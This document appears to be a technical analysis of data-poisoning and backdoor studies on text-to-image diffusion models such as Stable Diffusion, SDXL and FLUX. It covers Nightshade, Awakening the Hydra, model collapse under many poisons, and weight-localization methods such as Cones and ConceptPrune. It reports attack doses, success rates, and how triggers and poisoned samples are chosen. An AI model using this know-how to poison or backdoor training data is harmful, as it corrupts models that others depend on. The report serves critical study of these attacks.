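The two-poison experiment used a single pair, the dog and fantasy-art poisons described at the start of this report, with 100 samples for each. The main text shows the resulting impressionist cat in one figure of example images. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports success rates for this experiment, and the appendix doesn't include a second pair.

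The evidence is therefore one pair of concepts and a few pictures. It shows that two poisons can both work in the same model, but not that each works as well as it would alone. Showing that would require the success rate of each poison with and without the other. Suppose the fantasy-art poison reduced the dog poison's success rate from 85% to 75%. Four pictures in a row would still all come out as intended about a third of the time, compared with about half the time at 85%, so nobody could detect the drop from a figure.

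The pair is also an easy case, because an object and a style can combine in almost any picture and image generators train on many captions that name both. Two poisoned objects in one scene would compete for space in the image as well as for weights. A more demanding experiment would take many pairs, some close in meaning and some distant, and measure how much each poison weakens the other. The paper's only other evidence on how poisons affect each other comes from tests that poisoned up to 250 concepts at once.

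### How far one poison spreads

The group did measure interference with unpoisoned concepts. It poisoned one concept in SDXL, then tested others, sorted by the straight-line distance between their text vectors and the poisoned concept's. The table gives average attack success, again the share of pictures that CLIP did not recognize as what the prompt asked for.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poison samples | Success with 300 poison samples |
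|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the poisoned concept) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

A poison aimed at one concept damages the nearest concepts almost as much as its target. The total damage to the 70 concepts within a distance of 9 is equivalent to about 21 completely spoiled concepts with 100 poison samples, and 41 with 300. These totals exclude the error rate of about 5% that even the farthest group shows.

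The simplest version of the separate-parameters view, where two concepts share either all their weights or none, doesn't fit the measurements, even if close concepts share a compartment and distant ones don't. In the band from 6 to 9, 100 samples produced 22% success. For that to happen, about a fifth of these concepts would have to share the poisoned concept's compartment and fail as often as it does, while the others stayed at the background rate. With 300 samples, that same fifth would fail 97% of the time, and average success in the band would rise to about 25%. The measured average was 55%, so most of the additional damage must have hit concepts that 100 samples had left looking normal.

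Partial overlap more easily explains why the damage spreads outward as the dose increases. In the similarity formula, a neighbour changes by a fixed fraction of the change in the poisoned concept. When that change is small, CLIP still classifies the neighbour's pictures correctly, but as it grows, the neighbour's share becomes large enough to push them into another category. The formula matches the results only qualitatively.

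The farthest group is the paper's best evidence for coexistence, and much better evidence than the impressionist cat. It contains over 96% of the concepts tested, and its score of 5% is no worse than an unpoisoned model would get. If poisoning "dog" leaves nearly all distant concepts recognizable, a distant concept should be more or less unchanged when a second poison targets it.

But images can stay recognizable despite some interference. A disturbance of a few per cent, as in the 768-dimension illustration, would rarely change which category CLIP chose, so a model with completely separate parameters and a model with slight overlap everywhere would probably both score about 5% here. The average could also hide a few badly damaged concepts. The increase from 5% to 6% may be noise, but complete failure of twenty of the 1,929 concepts would raise the average by the same amount.

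Poisoning one concept can also damage related concepts, even when the connection isn't obvious from the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, a model poisoned on "fantasy art" also went wrong on a prompt for a painting in the style of Michael Whelan, an American artist known for his science fiction and fantasy book covers. The prompt mentioned neither fantasy art nor any similar style.

This could happen in at least two ways. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so its vector for Whelan's name may already resemble its vector for "fantasy art". Or the two vectors may be far apart, but the denoising network may use the same weights to draw dragons and glowing skies for both. In the second case, the distance between text vectors would not reliably predict which edits interfere, because the overlap would arise later, where the network turns words into visual features. Either way,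 the weights the poison changed to alter fantasy art also affect the images generated for Whelan's name.

### A poison without clean examples

Nightshade's poisons were a tiny part of an update that also contained tens of thousands of clean pictures. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on poison samples alone, typically 20 of them. The poisoned concept was "cat" or "dog", depending on the run, and the destination concept was one of four cartoon characters that circulate as hateful memes.

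The researchers then prompted the poisoned models for cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes. With one of the four memes as the destination, poisoning "cat" also made images of dogs, trucks and airplanes resemble the meme, although trucks and airplanes have no obvious connection to cats. Dogs were the most affected. Across all four memes, the effect was weaker for concepts less similar to the poisoned one.

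The researchers measured that similarity from pictures rather than text vectors. They had the original model draw 100 pictures of each concept and compared them using BLIP, a model that relates images to text. Even trucks, the concept least like cats, scored 60%. Each run had only three unpoisoned concepts, so the ranking is weak evidence for any exact relation between similarity and damage. But the spread of damage to trucks is hard to explain if cats occupy separate parameters.

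Another possible explanation for some of the spread is the wording of the captions. The training captions and test prompts all had the form "a photo of a cat", with only the last word changed. Without any clean examples to correct it, the model could have learned to link the meme to "a photo of a" rather than to cats. But images generated from other captions also got worse. The group generated pictures for 2,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and compared them with the real photographs using FID, a score that is lower when two sets of images are more alike. The score rose from 40.4 for the original model to 91.9 after 20 poison samples for one of the memes.

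Larger doses did more harm here too. In one case the score rose from 46.8 with five poison images to 160.3 with fifty. But every run went through its images forty times, so the number of images and the amount of training both increased tenfold, and either could have contributed to the rise.

A poison spread to trucks here, whereas distant concepts in the Nightshade experiment were unaffected. The SDXL figures come from a newer model, and the two studies used different destinations and measures of damage that aren't interchangeable, but the most important difference is probably the clean data. If cats and trucks depended on separate weights, and training on cats changed only the cat weights, trucks would be safe even without clean pictures in the training set. If they share weights, clean pictures of trucks and many other things would push those weights back whenever the poison disturbed them.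 The contrast between the studies therefore favours shared weights that clean data protects. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same poison with different amounts of clean data.

### Later tests, including a transformer

The older Stable Diffusion models and SDXL use a denoising network called a U-Net. Many newer image generators instead use a transformer, the design behind most language models. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), who include several of Nightshade's developers, tested both types in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They altered images so that a captioning model described them wrongly, then used the images to poison 25 concepts at once, each with its own destination concept.

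A poison counted as successful when CLIP classified a generated picture as any of the dataset's 100 most common concepts except the one in the prompt. By this measure, the poisons succeeded 95% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% in SDXL and 99% in FLUX, a diffusion transformer. Unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored about 9%. With ordinary mislabelled pictures in place of the altered ones, the figures were 85%, 93% and 100%, in the same order. The results therefore extend to a transformer, but they don't establish that FLUX is more vulnerable, because at ten pictures per concept, the gap between 95% and 99% is about ten pictures out of 250.

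The experiment provides limited evidence about interference because the main text includes no test of unpoisoned concepts and no comparison of the 25 poisons with the same poisons planted one at a time. Testing unpoisoned concepts matters more than usual here because poison samples made up a quarter of the 12,500 image-caption pairs used for fine-tuning. A model that had lost much of its general ability to draw would also get a high score. The researchers observe that the pictures often match the destination concepts directly, which is evidence against total collapse, but the poisons could still have considerably affected other concepts.

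In a less extreme experiment from the same paper, the group trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poison samples for each of the 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the data in total. The poisons succeeded 97% of the time. Evidently, 25 poisons can all work in one model when most of the training data is clean, but it remains unclear how much they disturbed everything else.

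Backdoor studies provide some further evidence, though a trigger can be an unusual character or word, which is easier to keep separate from ordinary concepts than "dog" is. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) planted up to ten backdoors with different triggers in Stable Diffusion. Attack performance and the quality of ordinary pictures declined only slightly as the number of backdoors grew. The training method penalized any departure from the original model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, which protected that behaviour as clean data would.

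*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) planted up to 32 backdoors in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and left the denoising network unchanged. In one of its two types of attack, as the number of backdoors grew, a measure of attack strength began to fall and the altered encoder's output on clean prompts began to differ more from the original's. Nightshade-style poisoning normally can't reach the text encoder, so this interference isn't direct evidence of where the denoising network stores concepts.

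*Awakening the Hydra* reports that when different people add backdoors to the same model one after another, the accumulation can weaken the earlier ones. The argument from data sparsity doesn't rule this out because it doesn't cover sequential edits.

There is still little evidence on transformer-based generators. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) describes FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, particularly their text encoders, as largely unexplored in backdoor research. None of these later studies repeats the two-poison test with the missing comparison to each poison alone.

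### Attention maps and the missing comparison of weights

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues examined the internals of a poisoned model once, by plotting cross-attention maps for two poisoned concepts in Stable Diffusion 2. After poisoning, the bright area in each word's map followed the shape of the destination concept instead of the object the word named.

The maps confirm that the model had come to connect the poisoned word with the new object, rather than ignoring the word and drawing something arbitrary. They are much less useful for finding out which weights changed, because their brightness depends partly on the q vectors, which the network calculates from the unfinished picture. As soon as any part of the network starts to turn the picture into a cat, those vectors change, and the map for "dog" can take on the outline of a cat even if W_K is unchanged. A poison that altered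 only the value matrices would shift the maps in later layers and later steps, and so would one that slightly altered every weight in the network.

None of these studies compared the weight changes that each of two poisons causes, a comparison needed to learn how the poisons share the network. The impressionist cat is therefore still compatible with both the strict and the weak form of the parameter-separation hypothesis.

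The comparison would need at least three models, all updated from the same starting point on the same clean images. One would also get the dog poison, one the fantasy-art poison, and one neither. The third is necessary because the tens of thousands of clean images change the weights in much the same way in all three models. Unless that shared change is subtracted, the two poisons would appear to overlap heavily because of the clean images. It would also help to repeat the clean update with the images in a different order, because the final weights vary randomly between runs, and the effect of 100 poison samples could be smaller than that variation.

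## Experiments with hundreds of poisons

If every poison slightly disturbs the rest of the model, the disturbance should become visible once there are enough poisons. To test this in SDXL, Shan and colleagues picked 100, 250 or 500 nouns at random from the training captions and poisoned each one with 100 samples. They then used the model to generate pictures for 20,000 COCO captions and calculated the alignment score, which is CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its caption (higher is better), and FID (lower is better).

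| Model | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unpoisoned | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL, 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL, 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL, 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse than AttnGAN, and with 500 it did little better than random noise. The group's pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", none of which it had poisoned, also get noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts and look like noise at 500 to 1,000. "Seashell" is the most informative because its text vector is far from those of most other concepts, which makes bleed-through from a close neighbour an unlikely cause. This general loss of the ability to draw what prompts describe is collapse, which the researchers call "model implosion".

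Under the strict form of parameter separation, seashells should be safe however many other words someone poisons. Data sparsity alone doesn't predict the damage either, because at least half of the pairs in every update were clean. The weak form of separation does predict it. The loss of alignment at 100 and 250 concepts was 50% and 75% of the loss at 500, close to the 45% and 71% that growth with √N would give. This is weak support, because there are only three points, and neither score can get much worse than it is for noise, so the curve would have to flatten under almost any rule.

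### Damage to concepts nobody poisoned

Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment that compared poisoned and unpoisoned concepts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-caption pairs, with 40 poison samples and a random destination concept for each poisoned concept. Some runs used plainly mislabelled pictures as poison, and others used Nightshade's slightly altered pictures, which still look like what their captions describe. The poisoned concepts came from a list of 500 frequent nouns. The group then generated five pictures of each poisoned concept and of each of 500 other frequent nouns that were never poisoned. They counted a picture as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was above 0.236, a threshold that 90% of the unpoisoned model's pictures pass.

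| Concepts poisoned | Mislabelled pictures: unpoisoned concepts | Mislabelled pictures: poisoned concepts | Altered pictures: unpoisoned concepts | Altered pictures: poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 100 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| 250 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.625 | 0.604 |
| 500 | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.548 | 0.584 |

Poisoned and unpoisoned concepts did about equally badly, and the poisoned ones did better in half of the comparisons, so the damage was not specific to the targets. Synonyms can't explain much of it, since 78% of the nouns in the second list have no synonym in the first.

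A poison that works should bring accuracy on its concept close to zero, because the model then draws something else. When the same group poisoned a single concept with 1% of the training data, accuracy on that concept fell to 0.116. In the model with 100 mislabelled concepts, accuracy on the poisoned concepts was still 0.638. At 40 samples each, most of the poisons had evidently not worked, yet the model had lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on everything else. So a model can begin to collapse before it contains hundreds of working edits that could interfere with each other, and the number of poisoned concepts at which it collapses does not measure how many edits it can hold.

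The accuracy measure makes the decline look more abrupt than it probably was. The unpoisoned model's CLIP scores averaged 0.273 with a standard deviation of 0.028, so many scores lie close to the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve and poisoning lowered them all equally, a drop of about one standard deviation would reduce accuracy from 0.90 to 0.66, and a drop of 1.75 standard deviations would reduce it to 0.34.

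Still, the pictures changed a great deal. Ding's group found that most of the cross-attention maps resembled scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, such as "a photo of book under the clock", the maps for the two words became nearly alike, as though the layers no longer distinguished between them. Like Nightshade's maps, these can't show whether faulty attention ruined the pictures or the reverse.

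Other models also collapsed, in different ways. With mislabelled pictures, SDXL's accuracy on unpoisoned concepts fell from 0.882 to 0.565, 0.520 and 0.474 at 100, 250 and 500 poisoned concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy fell less, from 0.912 to 0.854, 0.827 and 0.740. But with 100 concepts poisoned, the share of its pictures that passed a visual quality test had already dropped from 95% to 29%, and many were a single block of colour. Pictures with almost nothing in them had evidently received passing scores from CLIP. Ding and colleagues suspect that the decoders of these two models handle unfamiliar input poorly. If so, some of the damage comes from the decoder and has little to do with how many changes the denoising network can tolerate.

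Training from scratch on 150,000 pairs gave a similar result, so the collapse isn't limited to fine-tuning. Accuracy on unpoisoned concepts started lower, at 0.762, and fell to 0.643, 0.537 and 0.516.

The group also poisoned 500 less frequent nouns, ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, and compared the result with poisoning the top 500. In both cases it tested the unpoisoned nouns ranked 501 to 1,000. The share of pictures that passed both the CLIP test and the quality test was 39% after poisoning the rarer nouns and 38% after poisoning the common ones. The sparsity of data for the poisoned nouns made almost no difference to how much the poisoning damaged other concepts, though sparsity does help explain how easy a given concept is to poison.

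Fine-tuning on clean data repaired some of the harm. After 500 poisons with altered pictures, accuracy on unpoisoned concepts was 0.548. Further fine-tuning on 5,000 clean pairs raised it to 0.652, and 20,000 pairs raised it to 0.734. With 30,000 pairs it was 0.718, still well short of 0.90. A single strong poison seems more durable. Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, and the poison still succeeded 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean pairs.

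The models and doses differ, but the rarity of individual words could plausibly explain the contrast. A word that appears in 0.1% of captions occurs only about 200 times in 200,000 pairs, so clean training would have few chances to overwrite an association planted on it. General damage would be repaired faster because every clean pair trains the weights that all pictures share.

### Alignment difficulty

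Ding and colleagues explain collapse with a score called alignment difficulty, which they calculate from the training data alone. They treat learning to draw from text as a matching task between two networks of points, one for captions and one for pictures. For N pairs of a picture xᵢ and a caption yᵢ, the score is

AD = (α/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

The distances D come from CLIP vectors and range from 0 to 1. The first term, the feature term, is the average distance between a picture and its own caption. The second, the structure term, compares the distance between the pictures with the distance between the captions for each pair of examples. The weight α is 0.8, so the feature term counts for most of the score.

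A picture of a chandelier with the caption "bird" raises the feature term because chandeliers are far from the word "bird". It can also raise the structure term, because the picture is far from other pictures with bird captions although the captions are close, and near other chandelier pictures although their captions are far from "bird".

When one concept is poisoned, the score can rise by little more than α times the poison's share of the data. With a share of 1%, it rose from 0.441 to 0.444. The group's first conjecture is that a model can therefore learn the poisoned dataset as well as the clean one, so the poison works and other concepts are unaffected. This conjecture is close to the modest argument from data sparsity, and neither depends on where the model stores anything.

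Their theorem covers many poisons. It assumes that clean examples of different concepts are perfectly separated: two pictures, or two captions, have distance 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't. The proof also gives every concept the same number of examples, n, and gives each poisoned concept its own destination. A clean dataset then scores zero. Replacing m clean examples with poison in each of P concepts raises the score to at least

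αmP/N + 4(1 − α)m(n − m)P/N²

which grows in proportion to P. The theorem is correct, but it is about datasets. No weights, layers or training steps appear in it.

The link between this score and collapse depends on two unproven steps. The first is the hypothesis that a model needs more capacity to learn data with a higher score. The second is the conjecture that when the score exceeds the model's capacity, the model responds to each caption with a weighted average of all the pictures that have become entangled with it, which may be meaningless. The group doesn't measure any model's capacity and says that its analysis can't locate the threshold.

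The training objective rewards reproducing the mix of pictures that share a caption, not averaging them. If half the pictures captioned "bird" show birds and half show chandeliers, a perfectly trained diffusion model draws each half the time. Blurred or meaningless pictures would therefore have to come from imperfect training. A shortage of storage seems an unlikely cause at 500 poisons, because the idealized 768-dimensional matrix could hold thousands of associations.

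The measurements fit the theory less well than the correlation suggests. In the fine-tuning runs with mislabelled pictures, the structure term fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144, although it should rise according to the formula in the proof. The group suggests that random destinations partly cancel out, and that poison pairs are more consistent than ordinary web data. The entire increase in the score therefore came from the feature term, which rose by 0.037, 0.094 and 0.189 when poison made up 8%, 20% and 40% of the data, almost exactly 0.47 times poison's share each time.

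The link is even more direct in a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The distance in that test was set to 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so the feature term is the fraction of wrong labels. The correlation between alignment difficulty and damage is therefore largely a correlation between the amount of bad data and damage.

The score also fails to rank the two kinds of poison correctly. It was 0.465 for altered pictures of 500 concepts and 0.470 for mislabelled pictures of 100 concepts. The model trained on the altered pictures had an accuracy of 0.548 on unpoisoned concepts, compared with 0.656 for the model trained on the mislabelled ones, so the supposedly easier dataset did more harm. CLIP places altered pictures fairly close to their captions, and the score probably doesn't reflect much of what an image generator learns from them.

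### The number of concepts or the amount of bad data

In the main experiment by Ding and colleagues, each additional poisoned concept put 40 more bad pairs into a training set of fixed size. Bad pairs made up 8% of the data with 100 poisoned concepts, 20% with 250 and 40% with 500. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of many different poisons from the effect of a lot of bad training data.

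Nightshade's experiment has the same problem. The paper gives two figures for the number of clean pairs in each update. With 100,000, the poison shares were 9%, 20% and 33%. With 50,000, they were 17%, 33% and 50%.

The theorem also doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned concepts, P, from that of the total number of poison samples, because it holds m, the number of poison samples per concept, constant while P increases. If the total, mP, stays constant instead, the feature term doesn't change. With 1,000 equally common concepts and a fifth of the data poisoned, the formula gives 0.16003 if the poison is spread over 250 concepts and 0.16010 if it is spread over 500. So by the theory's measure, the number of poisoned concepts hardly matters once the total is fixed.

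For a model trained on 600 million pairs, 8% would be 48 million bad ones. Far fewer might be enough if the effect depends on the number of concepts with a working poison rather than the share of bad pairs. We can't tell from these experiments which it depends on, and all of them used models that the researchers had poisoned themselves.

A proper control would keep the number of bad pairs constant and vary how many concepts they target. The extended version of the paper by Ding and colleagues has no such run. The closest is the test with a single concept at 1% of the data, which the group repeated in five models. Accuracy on 500 unpoisoned concepts averaged 0.832, seven points below the unpoisoned model's 0.90, though the group describes the influence as minimal. Poisoning 100 concepts at 8% lowered accuracy by 24 points. The concentrated poison therefore did more harm per bad pair than the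 dispersed one, the opposite of what one would expect if the number of concepts were decisive. The comparison is loose because damage need not grow in proportion to the number of bad pairs.

The experiments on image classes are evidence against a simple rule based on the share of bad data. Ding's group trained a generator on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 5,000 pairs, 50 from each of 100 classes. In a poisoned class, all 50 pairs were wrong. The group then used an image classifier to evaluate the generator's pictures of all 1,000 classes.

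| Classes poisoned | Share of fine-tuning data | Accuracy on unpoisoned classes | Accuracy on poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.735 | – |
| 10 | 10% | 0.724 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.567 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.190 | 0.000 |

The row for ten classes is strong evidence that distinct poisons can coexist. All ten poisons worked almost perfectly, and the other 990 classes lost about one point on average.

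With half the data poisoned, the unpoisoned classes lost 23% of their accuracy, slightly less than the 27% that Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost with 8% poison. Several differences could explain this. The ImageNet run had fewer bad pairs in total (2,500 against 4,000) and used a different measure of accuracy. Its poisoned classes also had no correct pictures in the fine-tuning set, so no word was paired with both correct and incorrect pictures. Severe collapse occurred only when no clean data remained, which is consistent with clean examples protecting shared weights.

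The CIFAR-10 models, trained from scratch, never collapsed in the same way. For each poisoned class, the group added 3,000 mislabelled pictures to 5,000 correct ones. Accuracy on the unpoisoned classes dropped from 0.964 to 0.620 with two classes poisoned, but was 0.679, 0.680 and 0.874 with four, six and eight. Bad data made up 11% of the training set with two poisoned classes and 32% with eight. The group explains that ten words are few enough for the model to learn every association, right or wrong. That would favour the number of concepts as the cause of collapse. But accuracy varies a lot between classes, and the 0.874 figure comes from only the two classes left unpoisoned.

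Nightshade's own test of training from scratch also suggests that damaging a model doesn't require a large share of bad data. Shan and colleagues found that a model trained on a million clean pairs suffered similar damage once 500 concepts were poisoned. At 100 samples per concept, the poison would have been less than 5% of the data.

The damage also depends on how strongly each example misleads the model, not just on the number of poisoned concepts and the poison's share of the data. Whether the poison for 500 concepts consisted of mislabelled or altered pictures, it made up 40% of the data, but accuracy on unpoisoned concepts was 0.34 with one kind and 0.548 with the other.

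A direct test would spread 10,000 poisoned image-caption pairs over 10, 100 or 500 concepts and compare the results with those from 10,000 pairs with shuffled captions. If the shuffled captions did as much harm, the model's collapse would be a reaction to noisy training data and would provide little evidence about whether the poisons compete for the same parameters.

The damage to unpoisoned concepts counts against the strict form of the claim, whichever cause proves more important. However, the confound makes it unreliable to treat 250 or 500 as the number of edits that fit in a diffusion model.

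### Five hundred backdoors without collapse

*Awakening the Hydra* describes a method that planted 500 backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, each redirecting one concept to a destination, with little loss of ordinary ability. Eight simulated attackers each fine-tuned the model in turn, starting from the previous attacker's version and using their own portion of the 500 concept pairs.

The paper tests several older methods on the same sequence. One of them, EvilEdit, uses a formula to rewrite the cross-attention matrices directly, without training images. The table gives results for concepts from LAION, scored with CLIP. Attack success is the share of pictures from triggered prompts that show the destination concept, and clean accuracy is the share of pictures from ordinary prompts that match the prompt.

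| Method | Attack success, 50 pairs | Attack success, 500 pairs | Clean accuracy, 50 pairs | Clean accuracy, 500 pairs | FID, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight editing (EvilEdit) | 75.2% | 19.3% | 56.2% | 18.6% | 80.9 |
| Backdoors in the text encoder | 73.6% | 62.2% | 90.1% | 79.2% | 22.5 |
| Nightshade | 82.2% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 56.7% | 21.6 |
| Hydra | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 93.4% | 20.1 |

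The unmodified model had a clean accuracy of 95.9% and an FID of 18.7. Going from 50 to 500 pairs lowered Hydra's attack success by about one point and its clean accuracy by half a point. People who judged a sample of 100 pictures gave slightly higher figures at 500 pairs, 97.5% for attack success and 96.6% for clean accuracy, but a sample that small leaves most of the pairs unchecked.

With direct editing, by contrast, attack success fell steadily as the number of pairs grew, from 75.2% at 50 pairs to 50.1% at 150, 30.2% at 250 and 19.3% at 500. This decline bears on the confound because direct editing involves no bad training data. If those figures are right, the number of edits can do serious damage by itself, as we would expect when edits with overlapping keys are added together without correcting for the overlap.

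There is reason for caution, however, because the paper reports exactly the same direct-editing results for LAION, COCO and ImageNet, on all six measures and at all four scales. The method needs no images, so the edited weights might well be the same each time, but the test results should still vary a little between datasets, as they do even for the unmodified model.

With 500 poisoned concepts, Nightshade's FID stayed near 22 here, whereas SDXL's rose to 47.4 in Nightshade's own paper. The images were still good but often showed the wrong thing, so poisoning 500 concepts evidently doesn't have to reduce a model's output to noise. Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be the intended effect, since ordinary prompts that contain a poisoned word should produce the wrong image.

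Hydra avoids collapse partly because backdoors add associations, whereas Nightshade overwrites existing ones. A Nightshade poison for "dog" competes with every clean picture of a dog. A backdoor keeps the meaning of "dog" and gives a new meaning to "dog" combined with a trigger. The clean and poisoned examples therefore have different captions, so one set of weights can fit both.

The method also trains on clean and backdoor examples together, and it penalizes interference between concepts when selecting triggers. *Awakening the Hydra* tests these two techniques separately, with 50 pairs. Joint training with randomly chosen triggers gave an attack success of 81.7% but a clean accuracy of only 25.0%. Selected triggers with ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success of 91.7% and a clean accuracy of 81.7%. Using both techniques raised these to 96.2% and 93.9%. Joint training alone did not protect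 the model's other concepts, and the choice of triggers contributed more. The associative-memory account would predict this, since in that account the overlap between keys determines how far an edit spreads.

The comparison's baseline, which uses neither ingredient, is supposed to come from LAION, but its four figures are the same ones the paper gives elsewhere for Nightshade on COCO. It would therefore be unwise to calculate how much either ingredient improves on that baseline.

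Other numbers in the study are hard to explain. The CLIP threshold is the 25th percentile of scores from clean pictures, so an unmodified model should pass about 75% of the time, but the reported rate is 95.9%. On ImageNet, Hydra's clean accuracy rose from 61.7% with 50 backdoors to 90.1% with 500, although more backdoors should not improve ordinary drawing. The gap between Hydra and the older methods is large enough that some errors would not erase it, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

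Even at face value, the result doesn't show that a denoising network can hold 500 edits on its own. Hydra also trains the text encoder, partly to make the backdoored prompts easier to tell apart. Much of the separation may therefore occur in the text encoder, which an ordinary poison can't change.

The study does add evidence on successive edits. When eight Hydra attackers modified the model in turn, each training on different concept pairs, average attack success stayed near 95%, so most of the earlier backdoors must have survived. In a separate test, 50 pairs were divided among six different methods, which modified the same model in turn. Hydra's attack success was 95.4% when it came last and 85.1% when it came first. On average, hundreds of later backdoors made with the same method did less harm to the earlier ones than about forty made with other methods.

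## Studies that look for a concept's weights

Poisoning experiments examine the images a model generates, so they give only indirect evidence about which weights a concept depends on. Other researchers have searched the weights directly, usually to erase unwanted content or add a new subject.

In most of these studies, researchers run a model on prompts that contain a concept and on matched prompts that don't, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". They score each weight, neuron or layer by how much it seems to contribute to the concept. Then they switch off or change the few with the highest scores, and check whether the concept disappears and whether the model can still draw other things.

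A concept is localized if changing a tiny part of the network is enough to alter it. Parameter separation also requires other concepts to depend on different parts. Testing it therefore means searching for the weights of at least two concepts and comparing the results, which few studies report doing.

The word "neuron" means a single weight in Cones and ConceptPrune, two of the methods below, but in NeMo, a third method, it means one output of a layer along with all the weights that feed into it.

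### Small sets of weights for single concepts

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, looked for parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that control one particular subject, such as a specific cat. They started with a few photographs of the subject and a made-up word to stand for it. For each parameter θ in the key and value matrices of the attention layers, they asked whether shrinking it towards zero would reduce the model's error L on those photographs. A small reduction in θ helps when

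θ × ∂L/∂θ > 0

They added up this quantity over many small steps and selected the parameters whose total exceeded a threshold. Setting those parameters to zero, with no further training, made the model draw the subject when a prompt contained the made-up word.

Each subject used an average of 1.32% of the parameters in the attention layers. Zeroing the parameters for a cat and for a wooden pot together made the model generate both in one picture. With some further tuning, it could generate four subjects at once, using 7.01% of the parameters.

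The group tested successive edits by teaching the model a particular dog and then a particular chair. With two standard fine-tuning methods, the model largely lost the ability to draw the dog. One of these methods updates every parameter, and the other updates the cross-attention key and value matrices and the new word's vector. Cones kept the dog's parameters at zero while searching for the chair's, and preserved the dog much better. The test covered one pair of subjects and was judged from example pictures, but it suggests that confining edits to small sets of weights reduces interference, and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't confine them on its own.

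Cones calls these parameters "concept neurons", which is a little misleading, because removing them makes the subject appear, and the original model presumably stored nothing about that particular cat. Cones therefore shows that a very sparse edit can add a concept, but not where the model stores the concepts it can already draw.

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, addressed that problem in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They searched its 16 feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each place in the picture after the attention layers have added information from the prompt. Each of these layers has two weight matrices, and the group searched the second. It scored each weight as

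|W_ij| × ‖h_j‖

where W_ij is the weight and h_j lists the values of the input it multiplies, over all the prompts in a set. A weight counted as a Van Gogh weight if it was in the top 2% of its row on the Van Gogh prompts and also scored higher on those prompts than on the plain ones. The group collected such weights over the first ten of fifty denoising steps and set them to zero.

This worked well. After the group erased an artist, an average of 94% of the pictures, across five artists, matched their prompts less closely than the original model's pictures did. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.5 to 16.9. When the group erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, a classifier recognized the erased object in 1.8% of the pictures meant to show it, compared with 80.4% for the nine other objects.

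Each concept's weights made up less than 3% of the matrices searched, and perhaps less than 0.12% of the whole model. The percentage is small partly because the method selects only from the top 2% of each row at each step. The finding is that removing so few weights is enough to remove the concept. Ten steps could have selected ten different sets, totaling up to 20%, so a total below 3% also suggests that the method selected mostly the same weights at each step.

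### Sparse sets can still overlap

Two concepts that each use 3% of the weights might use entirely different weights or the same ones. If concepts cannot share weights, at most 33 fit at 3% each, and 1,000 at 0.1% each.

The baseline for any measured overlap is the overlap expected by chance. If each concept used a random fraction p of the weights, two concepts would share p² of all the weights, or p/(2 − p) of the weights that either concept uses (their union). If p were 3%, they would share 0.09% of all the weights, or about 1.5% of their union. The last column of the table gives the proportion of one concept's weights that at least one of 100 other concepts would also use.

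| Share of weights per concept | Concepts that fit without overlap | Overlap of two random sets, as a share of all weights | The same overlap, as a share of the union | Share of one set that 100 other random sets also use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 | 0.09% | 1.5% | 95% |
| 1.32% | 75 | 0.017% | 0.66% | 74% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.50% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 10% |

Two small sets of weights chosen at random barely overlap, even though nothing keeps them apart. But with a hundred random sets that each contain 3% of the weights, hardly any weight in a set belongs to that set alone. If each of the 22,833 words in the LAION-Aesthetic captions used 0.1% of the weights, each weight would be used for 23 words on average. If each word used 3%, the average would be 685.

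In ConceptPrune, the weights for every concept come from the same matrices, which by the paper's figures contain only about 4% of the model's parameters. A concept takes up to 3% of the weights in those matrices, so they have room for about 33 separate concepts at that size. The paper's figure of 0.12% seems to leave room for more than 800 because it is a share of the whole model.

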